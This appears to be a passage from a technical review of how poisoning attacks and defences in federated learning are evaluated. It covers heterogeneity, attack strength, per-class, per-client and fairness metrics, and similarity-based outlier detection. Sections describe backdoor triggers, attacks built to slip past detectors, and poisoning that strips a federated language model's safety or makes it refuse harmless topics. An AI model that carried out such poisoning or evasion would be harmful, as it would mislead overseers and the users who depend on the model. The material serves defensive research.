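An easy dataset makes it hard to tell whether a defence stopped an attack or the attack would have failed anyway. Running the same attack against plain averaging helps distinguish the two. If the undefended model loses only 1 point of accuracy, the test can't show that the defence works.

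Khan and colleagues found the same dependence on the dataset in two more elaborate defences. FedRecover repairs a model after an attack by estimating most of the updates that clients would send in a new training run, which saves the clients work. It did well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but in the 2023 tests it reached only 79 per cent accuracy on FEMNIST and 61 per cent on CIFAR-10, even with no attack during the repair. Ordinary training reached 82 and 66 per cent. In one of the 2025 tests, the group trained a new model with the honest clients for 40 rounds. It reached about 80 per cent accuracy, against 76 per cent for FedRecover with the same number of real client updates. Comparing FedRecover only with the damaged model would not have revealed that this simpler method was better.

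FLDetector, the other defence, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. When malicious clients made small changes to their training data, FLDetector caught all of them on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without removing any honest clients, but it caught none on FEMNIST.

Both defences need a history of each client's updates, which a cross-device system may not have. If the server draws 50 of 34,000 clients per round, it selects each client once every 680 rounds on average. Many clients would never take part in a run of 500 rounds, and few would take part more than once or twice. This problem does not arise in a test where every client participates in every round, so such a test cannot reveal it.

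### Data heterogeneity

Researchers have to divide a dataset such as Fashion-MNIST among simulated clients, and how they divide it affects the accuracy loss. One common method, from Fang and colleagues, sorts the clients into one group per class. Each group receives a chosen fraction, called the bias, of its own class, and the other groups share the rest of that class equally. Clients have similar data within a group but different data across groups. Another method draws a separate mixture of classes for each client from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over proportions. Lower values of its parameter $\alpha$ make the mixtures more uneven.

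In 2025, Khan and colleagues compared the two methods on Fashion-MNIST, using trimmed mean and the attack by Fang and colleagues:

| Division of the data | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, bias 0.1 | 89 | 84 | 5 |
| Groups, bias 0.9 | 84 | 75 | 9 |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 88 | 80 | 8 |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 86 | 59 | 27 |

With ten classes, a bias of 0.1 gives every group an equal share of every class, so the first row describes clients with similar data. The loss in the last row is more than five times the loss in the first, although the clean accuracies differ by only 3 points. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much heterogeneity will help an attacker. Khan and colleagues attribute the larger loss to honest updates that lie further apart, which makes malicious updates harder to filter out. The Dirichlet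 method also gives clients very different amounts of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the class mixtures.

Khan and colleagues recommend the Dirichlet method because it resembles real federated datasets more closely, but the choice of $\alpha$ still matters. Shejwalkar and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$, which makes clients' data differ less than either Dirichlet setting in the table. The small accuracy losses they measured may be due both to how the data was divided and to the small share of malicious clients. A test with few malicious clients and $\alpha = 0.1$ would help separate these two effects.

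### Local training and scale

The number of local steps affects how much time the attacker has to act. In the original tests of FedRecover, clients trained an MNIST model with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, and an attack lowered its accuracy by 15 points, from 96 to 81 per cent. Khan and colleagues used FedAvg with carefully chosen settings and reached 98 per cent in 50 rounds. In their tests, the same attack lowered accuracy by 2 points, to 96 per cent.

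They attribute this to the shorter training, which leaves fewer rounds for the attack. Zhang and colleagues also found more damage under FedSGD in their benchmark. But the MNIST comparison changed the training settings, the number of rounds and the number of local steps all at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A fairer test would also compare FedSGD and FedAvg after the same number of rounds and at the same clean accuracy. To forecast the harm to a real system, the evaluator should use that system's own training method and number of rounds.

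The largest test in the 2025 review used questions and answers from Stack Overflow, with 342,477 users as clients. The server drew 50 of them in each of 1,500 rounds and combined their updates by plain averaging. The attack by Fang and colleagues did considerable damage when 20 per cent of the clients, or more than 60,000 users, were malicious. It had no effect at low shares, although the review gives the threshold as 5 per cent in one sentence and 2 per cent in another.

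Sampling alone can't explain why this attack failed at low shares of malicious clients. When 2 per cent of clients are malicious, about 64 per cent of rounds include at least one, which can be enough to control a plain average. The attack may have sent updates of limited size. The server also used Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running measure of recent update sizes, which limits how far a single huge update can move the model. A stronger attack on plain averaging might therefore still succeed at low shares.

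### Strength of the attack

About 40 per cent of the papers in both reviews tested only simple attacks, such as sending random noise, reversing the sign of an update or training on wrong labels. These attacks often do little harm even when many clients are malicious, so a low accuracy loss under them is weak evidence that a defence works.

Cao and Gong tried two simple attacks with fake clients, one that sent random noise and another that sent the reverse of the global model's last change. Both had little effect against defences such as trimmed mean. Cao and Gong suggest this was probably because the attacks pushed the global model in different directions from round to round, so the effects partly cancelled out. Their own attack always pulls the global model towards the same poorly performing model, so its effects can accumulate.

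Two strong attacks can also differ greatly in effect. On Fashion-MNIST with $\alpha = 0.1$, clean accuracy was 86 per cent. Under trimmed mean, the attack by Fang and colleagues lowered it to 59 per cent, a loss of 27 points. Another attack, which adapts its direction to the data and searches for the largest change that gets past the defence, lowered it to 51 per cent, a loss of 35 points. The defence, the data and the number of malicious clients were the same for both attacks.

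The hardest test is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. Khan and colleagues built one against FLDetector. Each malicious client works out the update that the server will predict for it, then adds a harmful change about as large as the usual gap between predicted and actual updates. On MNIST with FedAvg and 20 per cent of clients malicious, FLDetector caught none of the malicious clients and removed 1 per cent of the honest ones. With FedSGD, it again caught none but removed 45 per cent of the honest clients. Testing only the small changes to training data on MNIST would have shown perfect detection.

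## Harm that global accuracy does not show

Global accuracy gives every test example the same weight, so a model can fail completely on a small part of the test set while the total hardly changes. Let $s_c$ be the share of test examples that belong to class $c$, and let the recall $R_c$ be the share of those examples that the model classifies correctly. Global accuracy is the average of the recalls, weighted by class size, so the accuracy loss is

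$$L = \sum_c s_c \left(R_c^{\text{clean}} - R_c^{\text{attacked}}\right)$$

Suppose an attack lowers the recall on one class from 90 per cent to zero and does not affect the other classes. Accuracy falls by 9 points if the class makes up a tenth of the test set, but by only 0.9 points if it makes up a hundredth, and random variation can produce a change of that size. The 90-point fall in recall is too large to be random variation, since the standard error of a 90 per cent recall is 3 points even if the class has only 100 test examples.

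Global accuracy can hide large losses at a few clients. If 100 clients have test sets of equal size, and 5 of them lose 40 points of accuracy each while the rest are unaffected, global accuracy falls by 2 points. Gains can also cancel losses. An attack that raises recall by 10 points on one class and lowers it by 10 on another of the same size leaves global accuracy unchanged.

### A ruined class and a backdoor

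*Federated Art Chase*, written for a summer school in October 2026, describes a label-flipping attack that damaged a single class. Ten clients fine-tuned a model that recognises sketches of ten kinds of object, and the server combined their updates by plain averaging for 50 rounds. Malicious clients relabelled all the circles in their training data as donuts. When all ten clients did this, the final model classified 97.8 per cent of the 500 test circles as donuts. Global accuracy fell 9.70 points, from 97.62 to 87.92 per cent.

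Circles make up a tenth of the test set, and the clean model already mistook 0.6 per cent of them for donuts. The attack raised this share by 97.2 points, which corresponds to 9.72 points of global accuracy, almost the entire loss. A model that had become about 10 points worse on every class would show the same accuracy loss. A run without honest clients is not a realistic attack, but it shows that global accuracy gives little information about where the errors lie.

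The attack also damages the donut class, although recall may not show it. If the model still recognises nearly all of the 500 donuts, about half of its "donut" predictions are wrong, because it also labels 489 circles as donuts. Precision, the share of the model's predictions for a class that are correct, measures this damage. A confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted ones, gives both recall and precision.

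When three malicious clients held 64 per cent of the circles in the training data, the model misclassified 12.6 per cent of the test circles as donuts, and global accuracy fell by 1.14 points. Five malicious clients had no effect, because they held only 21 per cent of the circles. An evaluator of an attack on one class should therefore report the attacker's share of that class's training data as well as its share of clients.

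The backdoor attack in the same paper did much less damage to accuracy. Malicious clients added a small white pattern to a fifth of their training images, chosen from those that didn't show donuts, and relabelled them as donuts:

| Malicious clients out of 10 | Attack success rate (%) | Global accuracy without the trigger (%) | Accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 97.64 | – |
| 1 | 0.73 | 97.64 | 0.00 |
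| 3 | 21.87 | 97.34 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 31.27 | 97.10 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 54.71 | 96.84 | 0.80 |

With three malicious clients, the trigger worked on more than a fifth of the images, yet the accuracy loss amounted to 15 of the 5,000 test images. Each row comes from a single run, so losses this small may be partly random, but the rise in the attack success rate is far too large to be explained by chance.

When calculating the attack success rate, the evaluator should leave out inputs for which the attacker's answer is correct. This test used the 4,500 test images of objects other than donuts, each with the trigger added. Including the 500 donut images would have raised the rate without an attack from 0.42 per cent to about 10 per cent, because the model correctly labels most of them as donuts. The evaluator should also report the rate without an attack beside the result, since the model gives the attacker's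 answer for some images by ordinary mistake.

Tests of targeted attacks, and of defences against them, need to include the attack success rate. With five malicious clients, FLTrust cut this rate from 31.27 to 4.02 per cent but raised global accuracy by only 0.36 points, so accuracy alone would have made the defence look almost useless. The evaluator must know a backdoor's trigger to measure its success rate, so a low rate for a white pattern in the corner is no evidence that the model lacks a backdoor with another trigger.

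### Classes of unequal size

When some classes are much larger than others, global accuracy mostly reflects the large ones. Balanced accuracy gives each of the $C$ classes the same weight:

$$A_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} R_c$$

Khan and colleagues tested the difference in 2025 by removing 90 per cent of the images from every CIFAR-10 class except one. They then trained a model with trimmed mean and attacked it:

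| | Clean run (%) | Under attack (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global accuracy | 68 | 48 | 20 |
| Balanced accuracy | 52 | 27 | 25 |
| Recall on the large class | 86.2 | 64.3 | 21.9 |

On the full dataset, where all classes are the same size, the attack lowered accuracy from 70.8 to 42.7 per cent. After the attack, the model trained on unequal classes had a higher global accuracy, 48 per cent, but a balanced accuracy of only 27 per cent.

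The clean figures suggest that the large class also had ten times as many test images as each of the others. Always answering with that class would then score 53 per cent, so the attacked model, at 48, was less accurate than no model at all. (The attacked figures don't fit together exactly. A recall of 64.3 per cent and a balanced accuracy of 27 imply a global accuracy of about 45.)

Balanced accuracy is needed when classes differ in size and the rare ones matter, as in medical diagnosis or fraud detection. When classes are the same size, it equals global accuracy. Because it averages recall across classes, it can hide severe harm to one of them. If recall on one class out of a hundred falls from 90 per cent to zero, balanced accuracy falls by only 0.9 points, so the evaluator should also report the largest fall in recall on any class.

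### Harm to individual clients

Clients with unusual data can lose far more than the rest. To measure this, the evaluator tests the global model separately on data from each of the $K$ honest clients. If $a_k$ is the accuracy on client $k$'s data and $\bar{a}$ is the mean of these accuracies, the worst-client accuracy and the spread are

$$a_{\text{worst}} = \min_k a_k \qquad\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k - \bar{a})^2}$$

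Malicious clients don't belong in either figure, because the harm in question is harm to the others.

Khan and colleagues published per-client accuracies for FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset sorted by writer. In the clean run, the clients' accuracies clustered around the global figure of 82 per cent. An attack on trimmed mean lowered global accuracy to 66 per cent, and most clients scored below that. This can happen if a minority of clients scores far above average, or if clients with more test examples do better. In both cases, the global figure overstates how well the model works for a typical client.

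In *FairMean*, Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026) report both measures for ten clients with very uneven shares of CIFAR-10. Two of the clients trained on false labels, assigned either at random or by swapping classes in fixed pairs. The paper's table compares plain averaging with q-FFL, which gives more weight to clients on which the model performs badly, and with FairMean, which does the same but caps the extra weight. The cap matters because false labels also make the model appear to perform badly on a client, so uncapped weighting could amplify the attack.

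| Method | Attack | Mean accuracy (%) | Worst client (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | None | 71.5 | 54.6 | 6.4 |
| Plain averaging | Paired labels | 60.0 | 33.0 | 14.3 |
| Plain averaging | Random labels | 60.6 | 37.6 | 13.3 |
| q-FFL | Random labels | 60.6 | 46.3 | 10.3 |
| FairMean | Random labels | 61.5 | 52.0 | 9.2 |
| q-FFL with trimmed mean | Random labels | 32.7 | 0.5 | 20.2 |

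Under the paired-label attack, mean accuracy with plain averaging fell by 11.6 points and worst-client accuracy by 21.6. The worst client under attack may not have been the worst in the clean run, in which case it started from a higher accuracy and lost more than 21.6 points. Subtracting each client's accuracy under attack from its clean accuracy would give the exact losses.

With random labels, q-FFL has the same mean accuracy as plain averaging, but its worst client's accuracy is almost 9 points higher. FairMean improves on plain averaging by only about 1 point in mean accuracy, but by more than 14 points for the worst client. Comparing global accuracy alone would show little difference between the three methods.

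The last row shows that a defence can harm honest clients. Trimmed mean discards extreme values, and a client with rare data sends many of them. Zheng and colleagues argue that such screening can discard useful updates when clients' data differ. One honest client ended up with an accuracy of 0.5 per cent, far below what guessing would achieve. The clean results for q-FFL are identical with and without trimmed mean, which suggests that the server trimmed nothing in the clean run. These figures therefore combine the harm from the defence with the harm from the attack.

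Worst-client accuracy becomes unreliable when there are many clients with little test data. Suppose 300 clients have 20 test images each and the model's true accuracy is 80 per cent for all of them. At least one client will probably score 50 per cent or less by chance alone. The mean accuracy of the worst-off tenth of clients is steadier in a large system, provided the evaluator compares it with the same figure from the clean run. The spread in accuracy across clients is zero when the model fails equally on every client, so it is only informative alongside the mean.

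Per-client results are necessary when clients' data differ and each client depends on the model for its own work. For example, a hospital does not benefit from a model that fails on its own patients, even if the model works well on average.

### Gaps between groups of people

An attack can also make a model treat groups of people differently without changing its accuracy much. The groups may be spread over all the clients, in which case neither per-client nor per-class results need reveal the harm. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, measure it with two gaps. Let $\hat{y}$ be the model's prediction, $y$ the true answer, both either 0 or 1, and $a$ a sensitive attribute such as race or sex, also coded 0 or 1. The statistical parity gap compares how often the two groups receive a positive prediction:

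$$\left|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=0) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=1)\right|$$

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison only among people whose true answer is positive:

$$\left|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=0, y=1) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=1, y=1)\right|$$

For a model that approves loans, the parity gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates among all applicants, and the opportunity gap is the same difference among applicants who would repay. The parity gap can be large even for a perfectly accurate model if repayment rates differ between the groups. The opportunity gap avoids this problem but requires reliable data on who would repay.

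Li and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime, with race as the sensitive attribute. One in five clients was malicious and swapped the recorded race of the people in its training data. With plain averaging and uneven data, accuracy fell only from 65.5 to 64.9 per cent. But among people whose true label was positive, the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions (the opportunity gap) grew from 15 to 41 percentage points. This happened even though training included a reweighting step meant to make the model fairer.

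They also combined this attack with one on accuracy. Some malicious clients swapped the attribute while others sent updates designed to make the model worse. Under plain averaging, accuracy fell to 54.6 per cent and the opportunity gap shrank from 0.15 to 0.03. Under the median rule, accuracy fell by just 0.4 points, but the model became less fair, with the gap growing from 0.19 to 0.26.

A gap can shrink because the model has become less accurate. In several tests, the accuracy of a method called FairFed fell to 50 per cent and both its gaps fell to exactly zero, since a model that gives everyone the same answer treats the groups alike. Li and colleagues therefore accept a gap on COMPAS only if accuracy is above 60 per cent. The absolute value of a gap also stays the same if an attack turns a 15-point advantage for one group into a 15-point advantage for the other, so it is safer to report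 the rate for each group.

Evaluators who reuse these measures should check the definitions, because the GuardFed paper is inconsistent about the name of the second measure. It gives the formula for equal opportunity but calls the measure "equalized odds" in the experiments, a term that usually means the groups' false positive rates are compared as well.

### Federated language models

Most requests that users make of a language model have no single correct answer, so classification accuracy covers little of what the model does. Evaluators can still test it on questions with fixed answers or score the general quality of its writing. Neither test includes requests that the model should refuse, and an attack may make the model less likely to refuse them.

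In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on conversations stored by the clients. Malicious clients trained on harmful conversations instead. To measure safety, the researchers sent the model harmful requests and had a second language model judge its answers. To measure helpfulness, they used the first round of MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions whose answers are graded by another model.

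| Honest clients' data | Malicious clients | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | None | 75.8 | 2.72 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 20% | 20.8 | 3.18 |
| WildChat | None | 53.9 | 4.17 |
| WildChat | 20% | 10.6 | 3.78 |

With LMSYS-Chat, the safety score fell by 55 points while helpfulness rose slightly. With WildChat, safety also collapsed, but helpfulness fell too little to reveal it. The two clean runs, which had no attacker, differ by 22 points in safety, so the choice of ordinary training data also has a large effect. An evaluator therefore has to compare the attacked model with a clean run on the same data, not with the model before fine-tuning.

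Robust aggregation rules did not prevent the damage. With LMSYS-Chat and 30 per cent of clients malicious, the safety score was 14.8 under plain averaging, 20.6 under Multi-Krum and 11.4 under trimmed mean.

An attack can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients trained a federated model to refuse requests on a topic of their choice. As the share of malicious clients rose from 1 to 20 per cent, the helpfulness score fell only from 4.19 to 4.15 when they altered their training data, and from 4.20 to 4.07 when they altered their updates. A general safety score does not reveal this harm either, because refusing a harmless request is not unsafe.

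Tests of a federated language model therefore need two further rates, each compared with the clean run:

$$\text{unsafe answer rate} = \frac{\text{harmful requests that get an unsafe answer}}{\text{all harmful requests}}$$

$$\text{wrongful refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless requests that the model refuses}}{\text{all harmless requests}}$$

Evaluators should calculate the second rate separately for each topic, because an average over many topics would hide refusals on one. An evaluator who knows the attacker's topic can use the refusal rate on that topic as the attack success rate.

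### Why global accuracy is still worth reporting

Accuracy loss directly measures the success of an untargeted attack. In *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attacker chooses the loss in advance, such as a 10 per cent reduction, and steers the model towards it, so measuring that loss is the most direct way to tell whether the attack worked.

Global accuracy is also easy to measure, because it requires only one labelled test set and no cooperation from clients. Per-class recall and balanced accuracy take almost no extra work, since the evaluator can calculate them from the same predictions. The other measures need additional data: test examples from every client, the attacker's trigger, the group to which each person belongs, or a collection of harmful requests. These are easy to obtain in a simulation, but in a real system the clients' test data stays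 on their devices. The server would have to ask clients for their accuracies, and malicious clients could report false values.

Nearly every paper reports global accuracy, which makes it the most practical basis for comparison when test conditions match. In *A Survey for Federated Learning Evaluations*, Chai, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe the primary goal of federated learning as a model that predicts almost as well as one trained on all the data in one place. But they warn that a comparison on only some goals is unfair, because improving one often worsens another.

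Global accuracy has less random error than a figure for one class or client because it uses every test example. It is also a single number, whereas an evaluator who inspects 62 class recalls and 300 client accuracies will find a few that fell sharply by chance. To guard against this, the evaluator can choose the classes, clients and groups of interest before the test, or measure how much the same figures vary between clean runs with different seeds.

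## Measuring how far an update stands out

Most tests of whether an update stands out rely on its length, its distance from a reference update, or the angle between the two.

### Norm, distance and cosine similarity

Let $g_i$ be client $i$'s update, a vector of $d$ numbers, and let $r$ be a reference such as the mean of all updates in the round. The norm of the update is its length:

$$\lVert g_i \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} g_{ij}^2}$$

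The Euclidean distance from the reference is the norm of the difference, $\lVert g_i - r \rVert$. The cosine similarity depends only on the angle:

$$\cos(g_i, r) = \frac{g_i \cdot r}{\lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

The norm ignores direction, the cosine ignores length, and the distance mixes the two:

$$\lVert g_i - r \rVert^2 = \lVert g_i \rVert^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2 - 2\,\lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert \cos(g_i, r)$$

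Because of this, different tests can reach opposite verdicts. Suppose a model has two parameters, the reference is (1, 0), and the server either rejects updates more than 1.5 away from it or rejects updates with a negative cosine:

| Update | Norm | Distance | Cosine | Distance test | Cosine test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | reject | accept |
| (−0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1 | accept | reject |

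The update (3, 0) points in the same direction as the reference, (1, 0), but is three times as long. The update (−0.2, 0) points in the opposite direction but stays close to the reference because it is so short. Any very short update lies about 1 away from (1, 0), whatever its direction. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack of this kind, inner product manipulation, which sends a scaled reversal of the honest updates. An evaluator who reported only the distance would call this attack stealthy, even though it would look obvious from the cosine alone.

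*Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (Wang, Hu and Zou, 2023) lists 24 defences that use cosine similarity, distance or the norm. Of these, 17 use cosine similarity, 7 use distance and 6 use the norm, and none uses all three. An evaluator who doesn't know which defence a server will run should therefore report all three.

The cosine between two clients also depends on whether it is computed on their updates or their whole models. Wang and colleagues define the measures on clients' models, $w_i = w + g_i$. The shared starting model $w$ cancels out of the distance between two clients but not out of the cosine, so a high cosine between whole models is no evidence of stealth. For example, if $w$ has norm 100 and two clients send opposite updates of norm 1 at right angles to $w$, the cosine between the updates is −1, but the cosine between the models is 0.9998.

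### Choosing the reference

The mean of the round's updates is the obvious reference, but malicious clients contribute to it. In the earlier example of nine honest updates of +1 and a malicious one of −19, the mean was −1. The malicious update has a cosine of +1 with that mean, and every honest update has a cosine of −1. A server that discards updates with negative cosines would discard all nine honest updates and keep the malicious one. *Secure-CHG* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this test as the first filter of its defence.

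Distance does better here, since the malicious update lies 18 from the mean and the honest ones lie 2 from it. The gap still narrows as the share of malicious clients grows, because their updates pull the mean towards them. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) analyses the case where a share $p$ of clients is malicious and each adds the same bias $b$ to its update. Ignoring random noise, the mean moves by $pb$, so a malicious update lies $(1-p)b$ from it instead of $b$, and an honest update lies $pb$ from it. With 10 per cent malicious and a bias of 20, these distances are the 18 and 2 above. With 40 per cent malicious they are 12 and 8, and with half malicious they are equal.

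The coordinate-wise median limits the damage. If 20 per cent of clients send extreme values in the same direction, the median of each parameter moves to the 62.5th percentile of the honest clients' values. If those values are normally distributed, the shift is about a third of a standard deviation, however extreme the malicious values are.

FLTrust avoids this contamination by using the server's own update as its reference, but an honest client with unusual data may produce an update that differs from it. *FedGuard* (2025) warns that defences based on trusted data and those that compare clients with one another both weaken when clients' data differ strongly. Centred clipping, a rule in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, instead limits how far each update may lie from the previous round's aggregate. Current updates can't alter that reference, but any malicious updates that got through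 in the previous round have already altered it.

In a simulation, the evaluator knows which clients are honest and can use the mean of the honest updates alone. When measuring an honest client's update, the evaluator should also leave that update out of the mean, because each update pulls the mean towards itself.

This effect can be large. Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, trained a CIFAR-10 model with five honest clients, each holding two classes that no other client had. In the average round, 99 per cent of the pairs of updates had a negative cosine, and the mean cosine was about −0.15. Yet only 6 per cent of rounds had any update with a negative cosine with the mean of all five. If the updates had equal norms and every pair had a cosine of exactly −0.15, each update would have a cosine of +0.28 with the mean of all five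 and −0.40 with the mean of the other four. To predict what a particular server would do, the evaluator has to compute the reference exactly as that server does.

### Setting a distance against the honest spread

An update's distance from the mean of the honest updates depends on the number of parameters, the learning rate and the stage of training. To interpret it, the evaluator needs the honest spread, the range of distances and similarities among honest updates in the same round. An update at a distance of 5 is an outlier if honest updates lie between 1 and 2 from their mean, but ordinary if they lie between 4 and 9.

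The simplest way to use it is a percentile: the share of honest distances that are smaller than the malicious one. Suppose ten honest updates lie at these distances from the reference:

2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.5, 3.8, 4.4, 6.0

A malicious update at 4.0 is at the 80th percentile. Percentiles are easy to compare between systems, but with ten honest clients they move in steps of 10, and every distance above 6.0 has the same percentile. Dividing by the median honest distance, here 3.15, distinguishes an update at 6.1 (1.9 times the median) from one at 60 (19 times). Very low percentiles are also suspicious. For example, an update at 0.5 is closer to the mean than any honest update.

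Another yardstick is the largest distance between two honest updates. For a malicious update $g_m$, the ratio is

$$R = \frac{\max_i \lVert g_m - g_i \rVert}{\max_{i,k} \lVert g_i - g_k \rVert}$$

where $i$ and $k$ run over the honest clients. If $R$ is at most 1, the malicious update is no further from any honest update than two honest updates are from each other. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attack called Min-Max chooses its updates to meet this condition, so a low $R$ for that attack is true by design and tells the evaluator nothing new. The ratio also depends on the oddest honest client. If 19 honest updates lie within 4 of one another and the twentieth lies 12 from the rest, a malicious update 11 away from everyone has an $R$ of 0.92, even though it is far from nearly all of them.

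Both yardsticks treat the update as a whole. To look at single parameters, the evaluator can take the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values for parameter $j$ and compute

$$z_j = \frac{g_{mj} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The largest $z_j$ is a poor summary in a big model. With 62,000 parameters and normally distributed values, an honest update has about 170 values more than three standard deviations from the mean by chance. The root mean square of all the $z_j$ varies less and is close to 1 for a typical honest update.

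This measure can expose an update that is unusually close to the honest mean. In the A Little Is Enough attack, malicious clients keep every value within a set number of standard deviations of that mean. If each value lies 0.3 standard deviations away, the root mean square is 0.3, far below that of a typical honest client. A test that flags only large deviations would miss this update.

Measuring each parameter separately should also help detect Neurotoxin, a backdoor attack that alters parameters honest clients rarely change. The total distance may be unremarkable, but $\sigma_j$ is small for those parameters, so $z_j$ is large. Where $\sigma_j$ is zero, the evaluator has to set a minimum value for it and report that value.

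### Honest clients that look like outliers

When clients' data differ, some honest updates fail the tests as well. Gwardys and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with 20 honest clients for 60 rounds, using plain averaging, and recorded whether any client's update had a negative cosine with the mean. Lower values of the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ again mean more uneven data:

| $\alpha$ | Rounds with at least one negative cosine (%) |
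|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.3 |

At $\alpha = 0.1$, a server that discarded updates with negative cosines would have removed an honest client in about two rounds out of three, with no attacker present. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) similarly calls detectors based on distance or clustering brittle when clients differ strongly.

Norms also vary, partly because clients hold different amounts of data. At $\alpha = 0.1$, this meant that clients took between 1 and 240 local steps per round, and more steps usually produce a longer update. A long update from a client with a large dataset may be normal, so it is fairer to compare norms among clients that took a similar number of steps.

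### Similarity among the malicious updates

Even when each malicious update lies within the honest spread, the updates can be detectable because they resemble one another. To check for this, the evaluator averages the cosine similarity between updates over all pairs of malicious clients and compares it with the average over honest pairs. With 20 honest clients and $\alpha = 0.5$, Gwardys and colleagues found an average of 0.005 between honest updates, whereas five identical malicious updates would have an average of 1.

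FoolsGold, a defence described by Zhang and colleagues, relies on this difference. The server adds up each client's updates over several rounds, compares the totals, and gives less weight to clients that are too alike. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026) describes a similar check, in which the server computes how closely each update aligns with all the others and discards it if the score exceeds a threshold. Both checks penalise a high cosine, which FLTrust treats as a point in the client's favour.

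The Mimic attack shows why it is worth comparing updates with one another. Every malicious client copies the update of one honest client, which gives that client's data too much influence on the model. The distance between the copies is zero, which honest training would almost never produce. Zhang and colleagues call the copies indistinguishable from legitimate updates, but that is true only when each copy is examined on its own.

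Pairwise similarity can't help when a round has only one malicious client. It is also less informative when honest clients have similar data, because their updates then resemble one another too.

### The stealth score in PoiCGAN

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PoiCGAN*, reduce the comparison of the two groups to one number. PoiCGAN is an attack on systems that classify industrial images, in which malicious clients train on generated pictures with false labels. To score its stealth, the researchers use principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to reduce each client's model to two coordinates. They then average the honest models to get a centre $u$, average the malicious ones to get a centre $u^{\text{poi}}$, and take the inverse of the distance between them:

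$$\text{MIS} = \frac{1}{\lVert u - u^{\text{poi}} \rVert}$$

They call this the Model Indistinguishability Score, and a higher value means better concealment. They published scores for PoiCGAN and three older attacks on a set of pictures of power-line faults. The last column converts each score back into a distance:

| Attack | Score | Distance between centres |
|---|---|---|
| PoiCGAN | 375.2 | 0.0027 |
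| Targeted data poisoning | 67.5 | 0.0148 |
| Attacking-distance-aware | 66.3 | 0.0151 |
| Targeted model poisoning | 58.2 | 0.0172 |

In this test, PoiCGAN's malicious models were between five and seven times closer to the honest ones than those of the other attacks. The score does not show whether a gap of 0.0027 is small enough to escape notice, because it is not scaled by how spread out the honest models are. That gap would be invisible if the honest models typically lay 0.01 from their centre, but would clearly separate the malicious group if the honest models lay 0.0005 from it. The score also depends on the length of the updates. If every client sent updates half as long, the score would double, but the malicious models would stand out just as much.

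Because the score is computed from each group's average, malicious models on opposite sides of the honest ones could have the same centre as the honest group, and so an infinite score, even if each is an obvious outlier. Using only two coordinates may also miss a difference that lies in another direction.

Dividing the distance between centres by the typical distance of honest models from their own centre would make the score comparable between systems. It would also help to calculate the score in a clean run, with the same clients behaving honestly, to show how much of the gap is due to ordinary differences between clients, since two groups of honest clients never have exactly the same centre.

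### Cosine similarity late in training

Che and colleagues argue that cosine similarity stops working as the model converges, which they call "late-stage failure". In their account, all updates shrink towards zero and honest ones become random noise, so their average is close to zero and its direction is arbitrary. A malicious update that imitates the noise would then have a negative cosine with the average about half the time, just as an honest one would.

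Shrinking can't cause the problem alone, because multiplying every update by 0.001 leaves all the cosines unchanged. What matters is how long the mean $\bar g$ is compared with the updates that go into it. If client $i$ has weight $p_i$, the definition of the mean gives

$$\frac{\lVert \bar g \rVert}{\sum_i p_i \lVert g_i \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i p_i \lVert g_i \rVert \cos(g_i, \bar g)}{\sum_i p_i \lVert g_i \rVert}$$

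The right-hand side is the clients' average cosine with the mean, weighted towards longer updates. When the mean is short relative to the updates, the cosines therefore tend to be low. *FedPCD* (2026) proves a related bound, that under its own aggregation rule the mean can't become arbitrarily short compared with the average update as long as every client's cosine with the aggregate stays above a fixed level. For $K$ equally weighted updates of equal length at right angles to one another, the ratio is $1/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.22 with 20 clients. A ratio near this value means that the clients' updates have almost no direction in common.

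That situation can also arise early in training. In *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021) trained a model on Stack Overflow posts using FedAvg with 50 clients per round, and found that the clients' updates were on average almost at right angles to each other. After a small number of rounds, the norm of the mean update was accurately described as inversely proportional to the square root of the number of clients, as it would be for unrelated vectors. Under FedSGD, the norm fell only slightly as the number of clients grew.

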